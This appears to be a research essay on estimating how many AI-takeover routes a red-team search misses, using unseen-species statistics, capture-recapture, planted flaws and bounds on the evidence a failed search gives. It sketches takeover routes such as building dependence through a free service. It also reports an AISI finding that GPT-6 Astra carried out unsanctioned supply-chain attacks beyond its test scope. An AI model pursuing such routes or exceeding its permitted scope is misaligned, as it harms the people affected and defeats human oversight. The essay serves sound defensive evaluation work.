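A route that passes these tests is sound on paper. How much confidence it deserves depends on the kind of test it has passed.

| Grade | What has been established |
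|---|---|
| Syntax | A planner can read the description |
| Logic | The steps connect and reach the goal in the model |
| Simulation | The route works in an imitation of the target |
| Real execution | The route works on the target or an exact copy |
| Expert judgement | Qualified people believe it would work |

Expert judgement has no fixed place in this order, since experts can assess a route at any stage.

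Correct syntax is the easiest grade to reach. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, a 2025 paper on writing PDDL with language models, the best method cut one model's syntax errors on a standard planning puzzle by 97%, but its semantic errors by only 47%.

Few proposed routes are executed, even in computer security. In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) complained that earlier work on attack graphs had not addressed how to carry out the paths and confirm them, so they connected a planner to a penetration-testing tool. The problem persists in *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025), which describes how ALFA-Chains found 12 unknown attack chains on an example network where its designers had planted one. A red-team exercise executed one chain and confirmed that it worked, but the others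 were supported only by the planner's logic.

S3Eval, the pipeline that Cui and colleagues used to score CVE2AP's output, shows how several grades fit together. It has three layers:

1. **Syntax.** A program checks the structure of the PDDL, such as whether each fact has the right number of parameters.
2. **Solvability.** The pipeline writes a matching problem file, and Metric-FF looks for at least one plan.
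3. **Semantics.** A text-similarity measure and a language model acting as an expert each compare the actions with the CVE entry, and separately with an expert's version.

The language model can give a single true-or-false verdict or score each criterion from 0 to 5. The criteria include whether each action is feasible and whether any critical step is missing. When the model scores each criterion, a route passes only if its lowest score is at least 3, so a route with four fives and a two fails even though its average is 4.4. This rule is sensible for attacks because one impossible step makes the whole route unworkable.

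S3Eval reports a separate pass rate for each layer. An analyst building a tree should instead require each route to pass every layer in turn. Otherwise, the tree could include a route that a judge approved but whose steps have no plan.

The semantic layer would also need a substitute for its reference texts, which don't exist for a newly found takeover route.

### The grades a takeover route can reach

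Given a library, a takeover route can reach the syntax and logic grades as easily as any other route. Beyond those two grades, the steps differ in how high they can reach. The table gives a rough assessment of the free-service route.

| Step | Best evidence available |
|---|---|
| Offer a useful service free | Ordinary business practice |
| People come to depend on it | Past cases with other technologies, plus expert judgement |
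| Turn dependence into resources | A closed simulation in which language models play the customers |
| Defeat opponents | Logic and expert judgement |

A route's grade can't be better than that of its weakest step, so this route is graded as resting on logic and expert judgement. Better tests of the first three steps would improve the analyst's understanding but wouldn't raise the route's grade.

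Testing steps separately also doesn't show that they work together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of cybersecurity tests for language models, distinguishes between single tasks, paths of several steps and complete scenarios, because a model can pass tests of single tasks but fail to combine them. In the free-service route, for example, people might depend on a system while it asks for nothing but abandon it as soon as it makes a demand.

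Expert judgement is also weaker evidence here than in computer security. In *SoK* (2025), a study of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, experts assessed the stronger attacks that a language model suggested. They typically approved most of them, for example all five for one source paper and three of four for another. The numbers are small, and the experts were the paper's own authors, but engineers could at least test those attacks on a car. Without a comparable test for takeover routes, even a unanimous panel might be wrong about them.

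### Five routes or fifty

Before counting routes, analysts must decide when two descriptions refer to the same one. They can eliminate the obvious duplicates by removing unnecessary steps and ignoring changes of order that don't matter. The remaining decisions depend on granularity, which is how finely the analyst divides routes.

Suppose a search finds five ways for a system to make people dependent on it, and each works on the same ten kinds of institution. An analyst could correctly count five routes, ten or fifty, depending on whether they count the methods, the kinds of institution or the combinations of the two.

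Descriptions of the same attack can differ in their level of detail. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs of one security exercise by five language models and a person. The graphs have four to nine nodes, and the person's is the largest, although each contains one vulnerability. Gadyatskaya and colleagues draw three attacks on a server both as a flat list and as a deeper tree. The list repeats the login step under every attack, while the tree includes it only once, so counting leaves would give different totals for the same attacks.

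*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes attack trees from an application's source code. Its count is twenty times higher if steps are counted instead of threats. For each of seven applications, the system produced on average 12 threats, 14 trees and about 240 steps, which it matched to 89 different techniques in MITRE ATT&CK.

ThreatForest did poorly at matching steps to a catalogue, a seemingly objective way to merge duplicates. It compared the wording of each step with that of each technique, and a panel of language models found only 29% of the 1,683 matches defensible. When Leo and colleagues had a language model do the whole job in a single call, 63% of the matches were defensible.

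The errors matter especially in a search for omissions. In one test, all but one of 1,585 steps matched some technique at ThreatForest's similarity threshold. A new step would almost certainly have been matched to an existing technique, and an analyst merging by technique would have deleted it as a duplicate. Doubling the threshold left about half the steps unmatched, but a step can go unmatched because its author worded it oddly, not only because it is new.

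Whether a route counts as new also depends on the catalogue it is compared with, so a high count of new routes can be a sign that the catalogue is out of date. *SynAT* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generated 121 attack trees from programmers' discussions on the website Stack Overflow. Experienced security staff at Huawei judged that 20 might contain attacks new to the CVE list and 24 might contain attacks new to CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. They rejected only 13 as duplicates of trees in Huawei's own database, but nobody had updated most of that database for four years.

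These choices affect every later estimate of how much a search has missed. Suppose the search in the example above found each of the fifty routes once. In a fine count, no route has been found twice, which suggests that many remain to be found. In a coarse count, the same search has found each of five routes ten times and may well have found them all.

The most useful rule for a defender is probably to merge two routes if the same safeguards would stop both. Analysts should choose the rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that gives the count they prefer. They should also report the count at a second level of detail, to show how much their conclusions depend on the level they chose first.

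### The judge's dilemma

A judge has to decide which proposed routes are sound. A weak judge may discard a sound route because it can't follow the reasoning, while a lenient judge fills the tree with unsound ones. Suppose 1,000 proposals include 50 sound ones. The acceptance rates below are made up.

| Judge | Accepts of sound routes | Accepts of false routes | Sound routes in the tree | False routes in the tree |
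|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | 45 | 190 |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 |

About four-fifths of the routes in the lenient judge's tree are unsound. The strict judge's tree has a much smaller share of unsound routes, but it leaves out 30 sound ones, and no one is likely to look for them again. Strict judging therefore recreates the problem of omitted routes that the search was meant to solve.

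In Jiang and colleagues' study, the Huawei staff who judged the trees rejected the duplicates and also turned down six trees because they were hard to understand. That is a fair reason to keep a tree out of a reference database, but it doesn't show that the attacks were impossible.

Language models, by contrast, tend to judge too leniently. Leo and colleagues cite research which found this, and also found that the models favour their own output and agree only moderately with people. To counter this, ThreatForest's evaluation uses three language-model raters with different instructions. One is generally critical, another penalises anything with no basis in the application's description, and the third looks for gaps and inventions. A fourth model, the verifier, can only confirm the median score or lower it by citing a specific defect. Human experts can then review the verdicts, though the published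 scores don't depend on that review.

The panel was stricter than a single judge from another family of models, so the method seems to reduce leniency. It doesn't help when all three raters fail to understand a sound route, because the verifier can't raise a score. An analyst looking for omissions could add a second verifier that is allowed to raise a score if it supplies the explanation the raters were missing.

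The raters agreed fairly well on whether a technique matched a step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But models trained on similar text can share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer.

### Checking one step at a time

A judge who can't follow a whole route may still be able to follow each step. The analyst can ask the proposer to write the route as a list of small steps in the format of an action library. A planner then checks that the steps connect, and the judge only has to decide whether each step's description is true. If the judge rejects a step, the proposer knows which one to explain or repair.

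This helps a weak judge, but small errors add up over a long route. If the judge accepts each sound step with probability q, and the verdicts are independent, a sound route of k steps passes with probability qᵏ. At q = 95%, a ten-step route passes 60% of the time and a thirty-step route only 21%. Analysts are also most likely to have missed the long routes. When the judge rejects a step, the analyst should therefore ask for more detail before discarding the route.

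Splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't always make it easier to check. "Persuade the government" is too broad to check, but splitting it into twenty conversations wouldn't tell the judge whether the government would agree. A step might also depend on a scientific idea that the judge doesn't understand at any level of detail. If a language model keeps revising until the judge approves, it may learn to write steps that merely sound acceptable, much as CVE2AP's feedback loop could reward a model for deleting an inconvenient precondition.

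Analysts can measure a judge's errors by mixing in routes whose status they already know. If the judge accepts a fraction a of the known sound routes and b of the known false ones, and accepts a fraction r of the new proposals, the estimated share of sound routes among the proposals is

s = (r − b) / (a − b)

The lenient judge in the table accepts 235 of 1,000 proposals, so s = (0.235 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 5%, or 50 sound routes, which is correct. The formula doesn't identify which accepted routes are sound. It is also very sensitive to b when most proposals are false. If the analyst had measured b as 22% instead of 20%, the estimate would fall to 22 routes.

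For takeover, the known sound routes would have to come from another field, such as computer security, where people have carried them out. A judge's error rates on network attacks may be a poor predictor of its error rates on persuasion or economic dependence. Analysts should therefore keep a separate list of rejected takeover routes, with the reason for each rejection, so that a better judge can review them later.

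## Estimating how many routes the search has missed

After analysts check and merge the routes a search found, they still need to know how many it missed. Ecologists face the same question when they count insects. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a survey in which 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest. They identified 6,144 species, but a sample like this usually misses many of the rarest ones. Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem. They estimate the number of missed species from how often each observed species turned up, because species that appeared only once or twice suggest that others could easily have been missed.

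The same methods work for an AI red team if each successful run counts as an animal and its route as the species.

### Routes found only once

Suppose a red team attacks a simulated company and succeeds in 200 runs, which analysts sort into 40 routes. Eighteen routes appear once, nine appear twice, and the other 13 account for the remaining 164 runs. Let n be the number of successful runs, f₁ the number of routes seen once and f₂ the number seen twice.

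The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 18 / 200 = 9%

The estimate works because each run can be compared with the other 199. If none of them used its route, that run would have been a discovery had it come last. This is true of 18 of the 200 runs, so the chance that the next successful run uses a new route is about 9%.

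The statistician Anne Chao devised a lower estimate of the number of unseen routes:

unseen routes ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 18² / (2 × 9) = 18

To derive this formula, suppose the red team would use a rare route λ times in 200 runs, on average. The probabilities that it uses the route zero, one or two times are then roughly e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2, respectively. Summing each probability over all routes gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen routes), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂ for these expected values, and rearranging this gives Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only if every route has the same λ. If some routes are much rarer than others, more than 18 may be missing.

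The red team has therefore found at most about 40 of 58 routes, or 69%, although those 40 account for about 91% of the probability. The 91% is reassuring if the attacker will choose routes as the red team does, but an attacker who looks for an undefended route needs only one of the other 18.

Analysts can also predict what more searching would achieve. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a formula for the number of new species that m more samples should reveal:

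new routes ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

With f₀ = 18, another 200 successful runs should reveal about 11 new routes and reduce the missing mass to about 3%. If each run is expensive, the analysts can use these estimates to decide whether to do more.

Chao's estimate is unstable in small samples. If six routes rather than nine had appeared twice, it would have been 27 unseen routes. Both estimates also depend on how finely routes are distinguished, since merging similar routes usually leaves fewer that appeared only once.

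### Testing the estimates on software

Böhme became interested in these methods after learning about a company whose fuzzer, a program that tests software with unusual inputs, helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how long to run the fuzzer, and the company told him that the decision was based mostly on experience.

*STADS* treats each input as an animal and the path the software takes through its code as the species. Böhme illustrates this with a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, an image-handling software library. The table shows the estimates from the first day.

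| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input reveals a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The estimates correctly suggested continuing at 12 hours and stopping at 24, but the fuzzer's normal display might have led a tester to do the reverse. It shows the time since the fuzzer last found a new path, which was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

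Böhme then tested the estimates on six open-source programs, running a version of the fuzzer AFL ten times on each. The reference value was the method's own estimate after 100 hours. For four programs, the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. These results are encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal an error that persisted for the full 100 hours.

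A longer test of libxml2, one of the slower programs, provides better evidence. After 100 hours, the fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths, which the method estimated was only 66% of the total. When Böhme let the fuzzer run for 800 hours, it reached a total of about 10,800 paths, confirming that many had been missing at 100 hours.

### When the searcher learns

Good–Turing and Chao's formula both assume that the probability of finding each species stays the same. AFL breaks this assumption because it saves inputs that reach new paths and tries variations on them, which makes nearby paths easier to find. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

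In the week-long test, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before six hours. Then it rose sharply, and the estimated share of paths found fell. In one later run on the same library, the number stayed near 2,000 until about 65 hours and then jumped to about 2,500. Böhme explains that such a jump can happen when the fuzzer guesses a "magic number", a code that an input must contain before the software will process the rest.

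Takeover routes could have a similar bottleneck. If a simulated company gives an AI system authority over its accounts only after a long period of good behaviour, a red team might never get that far. The team would stop finding new routes, and its list would look nearly complete even though it lacked every route that needs control of the accounts.

AFL's bias fades because AFL learns by finding new paths, which become scarcer. An AI agent can also learn from its failures, as the sequential attacker in Wallace and colleagues' experiment did, so the agent's probabilities could keep changing long after it stops finding new routes.

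Learning can push the estimate either way. A red team that repeats whatever worked last time will find few routes only once, so the estimate of the missing mass will be too low. If the red team avoids routes it has already used, every route appears once and f₁/n is always 100%, even when nothing is left to find. Böhme says his framework does not apply to programs that deliberately try a different path each time. The framework also wouldn't apply to a planner whose user kept asking for a plan it had not produced before.

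Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, later developed more accurate estimators of missing mass. These estimators have a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, and they beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs with at least as many samples as classes. But Lee and Böhme assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, so the estimators don't correct for adaptive bias.

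Böhme suggests comparing predictions with results during the search. In the 200-run example, the analysts expect about 11 new routes from the next 200 successful runs. If the red team finds 25, the first estimate was probably too low, perhaps because the red team has learned something. Analysts could also stop the red team's training, clear its memory before each run, and base the estimate only on runs made under those conditions. This would remove most of the adaptive bias, but the estimate would apply to a weaker attacker than one that can learn.

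### Comparing two searchers

Another way to estimate the total is to compare the finds of two searchers. Ecologists do something similar when they mark the fish in one catch, release them and count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose searcher A finds a routes, searcher B finds b routes, and m routes are on both lists. If A's success with a route has no bearing on B's, the share of A's routes that B also found should be about the same as the share of all N routes that B found:

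m / a ≈ b / N, so N ≈ ab / m

Suppose A finds 40 routes and B finds 30. If they share ten, the formula estimates 120 routes in total. The searchers have found 60 different routes between them, so about 60 are missing. If they share 24, they have found 46 of an estimated 50, so about four are missing. A small overlap therefore suggests that many routes remain to be found.

This method doesn't need a record of repeated successes, so unlike Good–Turing, it also works for planners and language models that list each route only once. Analysts could use it on takeover trees that two people drew separately. Oliveira and colleagues suspected that such trees would have almost nothing in common. If so, both trees must be far from complete.

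### How often people rediscover a flaw

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often separate parties discover the same software flaw. The rate was 12.7% across the whole dataset, higher than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier studies. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9% for Android in 2016 and 2017.

The 12.7% rate pools reports from many parties over several years, so it is not one searcher's chance of finding a flaw that another had found. If it were, the overlap formula would imply that each searcher finds only about an eighth of all flaws. Developers also usually fix a flaw after learning about it, and nobody can rediscover it after that. This may partly explain why more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure.

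Slides from a 2017 talk at the Black Hat security conference that covered both the study and RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* offer two explanations for low rediscovery rates. Flaws may be so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. The difference matters to a defender because fixing one of a thousand easily found flaws does little good, while fixing one of a few that are hard to find could stop most attackers.

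The rate also depends on the data and how researchers count duplicates. The slides gave 6.2% for Chrome, from 108 duplicates in a sample of 1,739 flaws, but the revised paper gave 10.8% later the same year.

### Searchers that miss the same routes

The overlap formula can be badly wrong even if the searchers never communicate. Suppose there are 100 routes, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each searcher has an 80% chance of finding any easy route and a 2% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 41 routes, and they share 32. The formula gives 41 × 41 / 32, or about 53 routes in total. The searchers have found 50 between them, so only about three seem to be missing. In fact 50 are missing, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

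The formula underestimates the total here because a route that A has found is probably easy to find, which makes B much more likely to find it too. It overestimates the total when searchers divide the work. If one looks only for hacking routes and the other only for persuasion routes, they find no routes in common, and the formula gives an infinite total.

Language models may be especially prone to missing the same routes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes what many models have in common, including overlapping training data and similar designs and training methods. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended prompts, then measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It reported that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave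 strikingly similar answers.

A later re-examination of answers from 43 of the original models, described in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), weakens this evidence. In its example, the prompt asks for a metaphor involving time, and one answer might compare time to a river while another compares it to a thief who steals hours. Pairs with different ideas like these still had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, partly because both answers were in the same language, on the same topic and about the same length. These shared features account for much of the similarity that had seemed to show that models think alike.

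*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, 2026) compares 18 models on 25 measures and also concludes that embeddings can exaggerate the models' similarity. But Qiu finds that models still tend to say similar things in different words. An analyst who merged routes by comparing their wording could therefore count two models' versions of one idea as separate discoveries, which would make the overlap look too small and the estimated total too high. If the analyst merged the routes correctly, the total would instead be too low, because the models miss some of the same routes.

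Qiu found that between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, while answers from different models did not. A second model is therefore likely to be a better check than a second run of the same model. People may be better still, since *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that human answers to creative tasks varied more than those of different language models. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the human ones.

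These studies used creative prompts, which differ greatly from attack routes, so they only suggest that searchers may share blind spots. To measure shared blind spots, analysts need a set of known routes so they can check whether two searchers miss the same ones.

### Planted flaws and the AI Cyber Challenge

Testers can create a set of known flaws by planting them before the search begins. If they plant K flaws and the searcher finds k of them, its recall (the share it finds) is k/K. If it also finds r real flaws, and real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about r ÷ (k/K) real flaws in total.

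The US defence research agency DARPA ran a large test of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge. In its August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software for 63 planted flaws, working for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the organisers made most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones. This prevented the language models from remembering the answers from their training data.

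According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, a recall of 86%, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which would have made the recall 77%, and later corrected the number.

The 86% is the combined recall of all seven systems. Some of them, including those that finished second and third, stopped working long before the end. Planted flaws therefore measure a system's recall with its breakdowns included, which may be lower than the recall its methods could achieve.

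Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were by running an ordinary fuzzer without a language model. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C software but only four of the 23 in Java software, or 34 of 63 overall. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Some of these required an input in a complicated format, such as a particular kind of PDF file, which random changes are unlikely to produce.

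These results allow a rare test of the overlap formula against a known total. If DARPA and Zhang and colleagues counted the planted flaws in the same way, the fuzzer found 54 − 22 = 32 of the flaws that the AI systems found. The formula then gives a total of 54 × 34 / 32, or about 57 flaws. Together, the AI systems and the fuzzer found 56, so an analyst who didn't know the true total would conclude that about one was missing, when in fact seven were. The two searchers were far from independent, because nearly all the AI systems included a fuzzer and the flaws varied greatly in difficulty.

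Two of the seven missed flaws required the systems to work through encryption or similar calculations, where the language models kept making mistakes. Others lay behind an easier flaw in the same program. Each time a system triggered the easy flaw, the program stalled, and the system couldn't explore further. An agent searching for takeover routes could have the same problem if one easy route ended every run. Analysts could block that route and search again, as Boddy and colleagues did in Bob's office.

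The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. At 86% recall, the totals would be about 21 and 29, which would leave only three or four real flaws undiscovered in 54 million lines of code, and that is hard to believe. Planted flaws were probably easier to find on average than real ones, some of which had survived years of testing. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find because they were meant to test patching rather than discovery.

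Testers could plant takeover routes in a simulation, for example by building in a forgotten account or a department that lends out computers, and see how many the search finds. As with AISI's 32-step network, a poor result would be more informative than a good one, because routes nobody has imagined may be much harder to find than planted ones.

Planted routes are still useful for checking whether two searchers are independent. If two independent searchers each find 80% of the planted routes, about 4% should escape both. If 15% escape both, the searchers tend to miss the same routes, and the overlap formula will underestimate how many routes remain.

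### What a failed search proves

Sometimes a search finds nothing at all, so there are no routes to count and no overlap to measure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint, calculates how much evidence of safety such a result provides. She compares two hypotheses about an AI model: that its risk is elevated (H₁) and that its risk is acceptable (H₀). Let q₁ be the probability that the test produces harmful behaviour if H₁ is true, and q₀ the probability that it does so if H₀ is true. The evidence from one trial that finds nothing, measured in bits, is

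|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

One bit of evidence against H₁ halves its odds. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a failed trial is nine times as likely under H₀ as under H₁, so it provides log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed trial provides no evidence, because the test is equally likely to fail under either hypothesis.

Kaur's examples show that a test's size or success rate reveals little by itself. The numbers are illustrative, and the last row follows from her formula.

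| Test | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits |
| Campaign that separates the hypotheses well | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| The same campaign, repeated independently | 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits |
| Campaign that cannot separate them | 5 campaigns | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

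The formula also applies to a search for routes if H₁ means that a route is open and H₀ means that none is. Then q₀ is the chance that the search reports a route that doesn't exist. A lenient judge raises q₀, which makes a failed search weaker evidence that no route is open. Suppose the checks are strict enough to make q₀ zero, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding an open route on each independent run. Each failed run then provides only 0.07 bits of evidence. Ten failures provide 0.74 bits, which reduces the odds that a route is open by about 40%.

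An analyst's conclusion should also depend on what they believed beforehand. If they thought the chance of an open route was 50%, a failed campaign that provides 3.17 bits of evidence reduces it to 10%. If they were 99% sure that a route was open, they should still be about 92% sure. Schneier's warning that an analyst may always have forgotten an attack suggests starting with a high probability for takeover trees.

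Kaur recommends measuring q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. She says laboratories often make such models but almost never report how often the test detects them. A planted route can serve as a positive control for a search. Combined recall in the AI Cyber Challenge was 86%. If false reports were impossible, a failed search of the same quality would provide about 2.8 bits of evidence against a typical flaw of the planted kind, but much less against a flaw that depends on encryption. If the model under test recognises the test and changes its behaviour, the true q₁ is lower than the measured one, even with a good control, and the failed search provides less evidence than the formula gives.

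Evidence from several trials adds up only if the trials are independent. An adaptive attacker bases each attempt on earlier ones, so Kaur counts its whole campaign as a single trial. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, learning from each, counting them as separate trials would multiply the apparent evidence by a hundred. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

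Adaptive search can still be a good choice, because a campaign that learns may have a much higher q₁ than the same number of fixed prompts. Kaur calculates that a fixed test with q₁ = 0.1% and q₀ = 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to match one campaign that provides 3.17 bits. But restarted campaigns may not be fully independent, because clearing a model's memory doesn't change its training. In the extreme case, five campaigns by the same model always succeed or fail together, so five failures provide 3.17 bits instead of 15.85.

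Fixed lists of prompts have a similar problem when many prompts share a template. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. Rescoring the same results can't raise it. For rare harms, the ceiling on a clean result is very low. Suppose testers want to distinguish a harm rate of p from a rate of p/2 and can run 100,000 independent prompts. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur recommends finding tests that separate the hypotheses better,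 or relying on other kinds of evidence, instead of writing more prompts.

Her mathematics is simple, as she acknowledges, but estimating q₁ and q₀ is hard. For takeover, a true positive control would be a world with a known open route to takeover. Analysts can only simulate such a world, so they can measure q₁ only for routes that the simulation's designers knew how to include.

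## When the red team is weaker than the system it stands in for

The 9% missing mass in the simulated company applies to the red team's next success, but the defenders want to predict the behaviour of a different attacker. In a study of takeover, the red team stands in for a future AI system that is probably more capable than any red team the analysts can run today.

Analysts outside the leading developers may have a stand-in that lags behind even current systems. In 2026, AISI found that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

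### The substitution condition

A developer can estimate the risk from an untrusted person or model by putting a red team in its place and measuring how much damage the red team can do. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the result is an upper limit on the risk only if the red team is "at least as dangerous" as the person or model it replaces. Elicitation, in the title, means the prompting, tools, training and time that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

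A red team of 100 full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for terrorists who act alone, because it probably outnumbers them and has more skill. But it couldn't represent everyone who will ever work on a model that anyone can download, since outsiders keep inventing better methods. Redwood Research suggests repeating the test as methods improve, but this works only while the developer still controls the model.

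This condition concerns total damage. Analysts who are looking for omitted routes need a stricter one, because a red team can be as dangerous as the real attacker overall but dangerous in different ways. Suppose a system has two routes, with these made-up chances of success:

| | Red team | Real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 40% | 10% |
| Route B | 0% | 30% |

The red team's best chance is 40% and the real attacker's is 30%, so the test overstates the risk. The defenders then block route A and run the test again. The red team now fails every time, but the real attacker still has a 30% chance through route B. The red team no longer meets the condition, although neither attacker has changed. Defenders who fix what a red team finds therefore have to check after each fix whether the red team is still an adequate stand-in.

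### How the missing mass transfers

Let p(r) be the share of the red team's successful attacks that use route r in the long run, and q(r) the real attacker's share. The density ratio q(r)/p(r) is how many times likelier the real attacker is to use that route. Suppose this ratio is at most W for every unseen route, so q(r) ≤ W × p(r). Adding up both sides over all the unseen routes gives

real attacker's missing mass ≤ W × red team's missing mass

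| W | Limit on the real attacker's missing mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 11.1 or more | 100% |

When W is above about 11, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. At lower values, the limit is a worst case. At W = 5, for example, the real attacker's missing mass reaches 45% only if the attacker is five times as likely as the red team to use each unseen route.

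Another 200 successful runs should cut the red team's missing mass to about 3.3% and the limit at W = 5 to about 17%. Lowering that limit to 9% would require a missing mass of 1.8%, which by the same formula takes about 320 more successful runs.

The weak point is W, which analysts can't calculate from the red team's results because it describes routes that nobody has seen. They have to argue for a value, which is hardest for long routes because small differences at each step multiply. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on individual security challenges. In finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had 85%. If a route needed ten independent steps of that difficulty, Astra would always complete it, while Sol would complete it about 20% of the time. In evading detection, the two models were almost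 equal, at 52% and 51%.

A uniform improvement wouldn't affect W. If Astra were five times as successful as Sol on every route, each route would account for the same share of Astra's successes as of Sol's, and W would be 1. W rises when a stronger system improves more on some routes than on others. The largest improvements are likely to be on long routes and routes that rely on a skill the red team lacks, which are also the routes a red team is most likely to have missed.

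In the extreme case, the red team can never complete a particular route. Then p(r) is zero, the ratio is infinite and the missing mass gives no limit. For example, in the purchase branch of the takeover tree, the system outpaces its opponents with new technology. A red team that can't do original research will never complete this route. But it may complete the other routes so often that none appears only once, and its estimated missing mass would then be zero.

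### An attacker that picks its best route

So far we have assumed that the real attacker samples routes, using some often and others rarely. A capable attacker might instead compare its options and take the best one. Its share q(r) is then 100% for that route and zero for the rest, so its missing mass is zero if the analysts have listed that route and 100% if they haven't.

Blocking the known routes makes the second outcome more likely. If the defenders of the simulated company block all 40 routes that the red team found, an attacker that chooses its route will pick one of the 18 or more that remain.

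The defenders need to know how well the best of those routes works, but the red team's results give little indication of this. The red team may rarely use a route because it seldom works or because the red team seldom thinks of it. In the second case, an attacker that does think of the route could succeed nearly every time.

Real attackers probably fall between these two types. They don't know which routes the defenders have blocked, and a failed attempt may expose them, so blocking the known routes still helps. But an AI system planning a takeover would have a strong reason to choose carefully, since it might not get a second attempt. For such an attacker, the missing mass is a better measure of the search's progress than of the danger.

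### One attack, three models

In September 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the software was outside the scope of the models' security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates in the first column. The second column follows from those rates if the runs are independent.

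| Model | Runs with a completed attack | Chance that 20 runs would all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | Unknown |

If testers had used Sol to predict what Astra would do and stopped after 20 runs, they would have had more than a one-in-four chance of missing this attack. They would have needed about 106 runs of Sol to reduce that chance to 0.1%, compared with 20 runs of Astra, and with GPT-5.5 they might never have seen the attack.

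These rates are less precise than they look. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs per model, Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as 6%.

Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's, but this ratio isn't the formula's W, which compares shares of successes. The rates also measure what the models did without being asked. A red team made from Sol would have instructions to attack, and might attempt this route far more often than 6.3% of the time. This is a good reason to tell a stand-in what to look for instead of waiting to see what it does.

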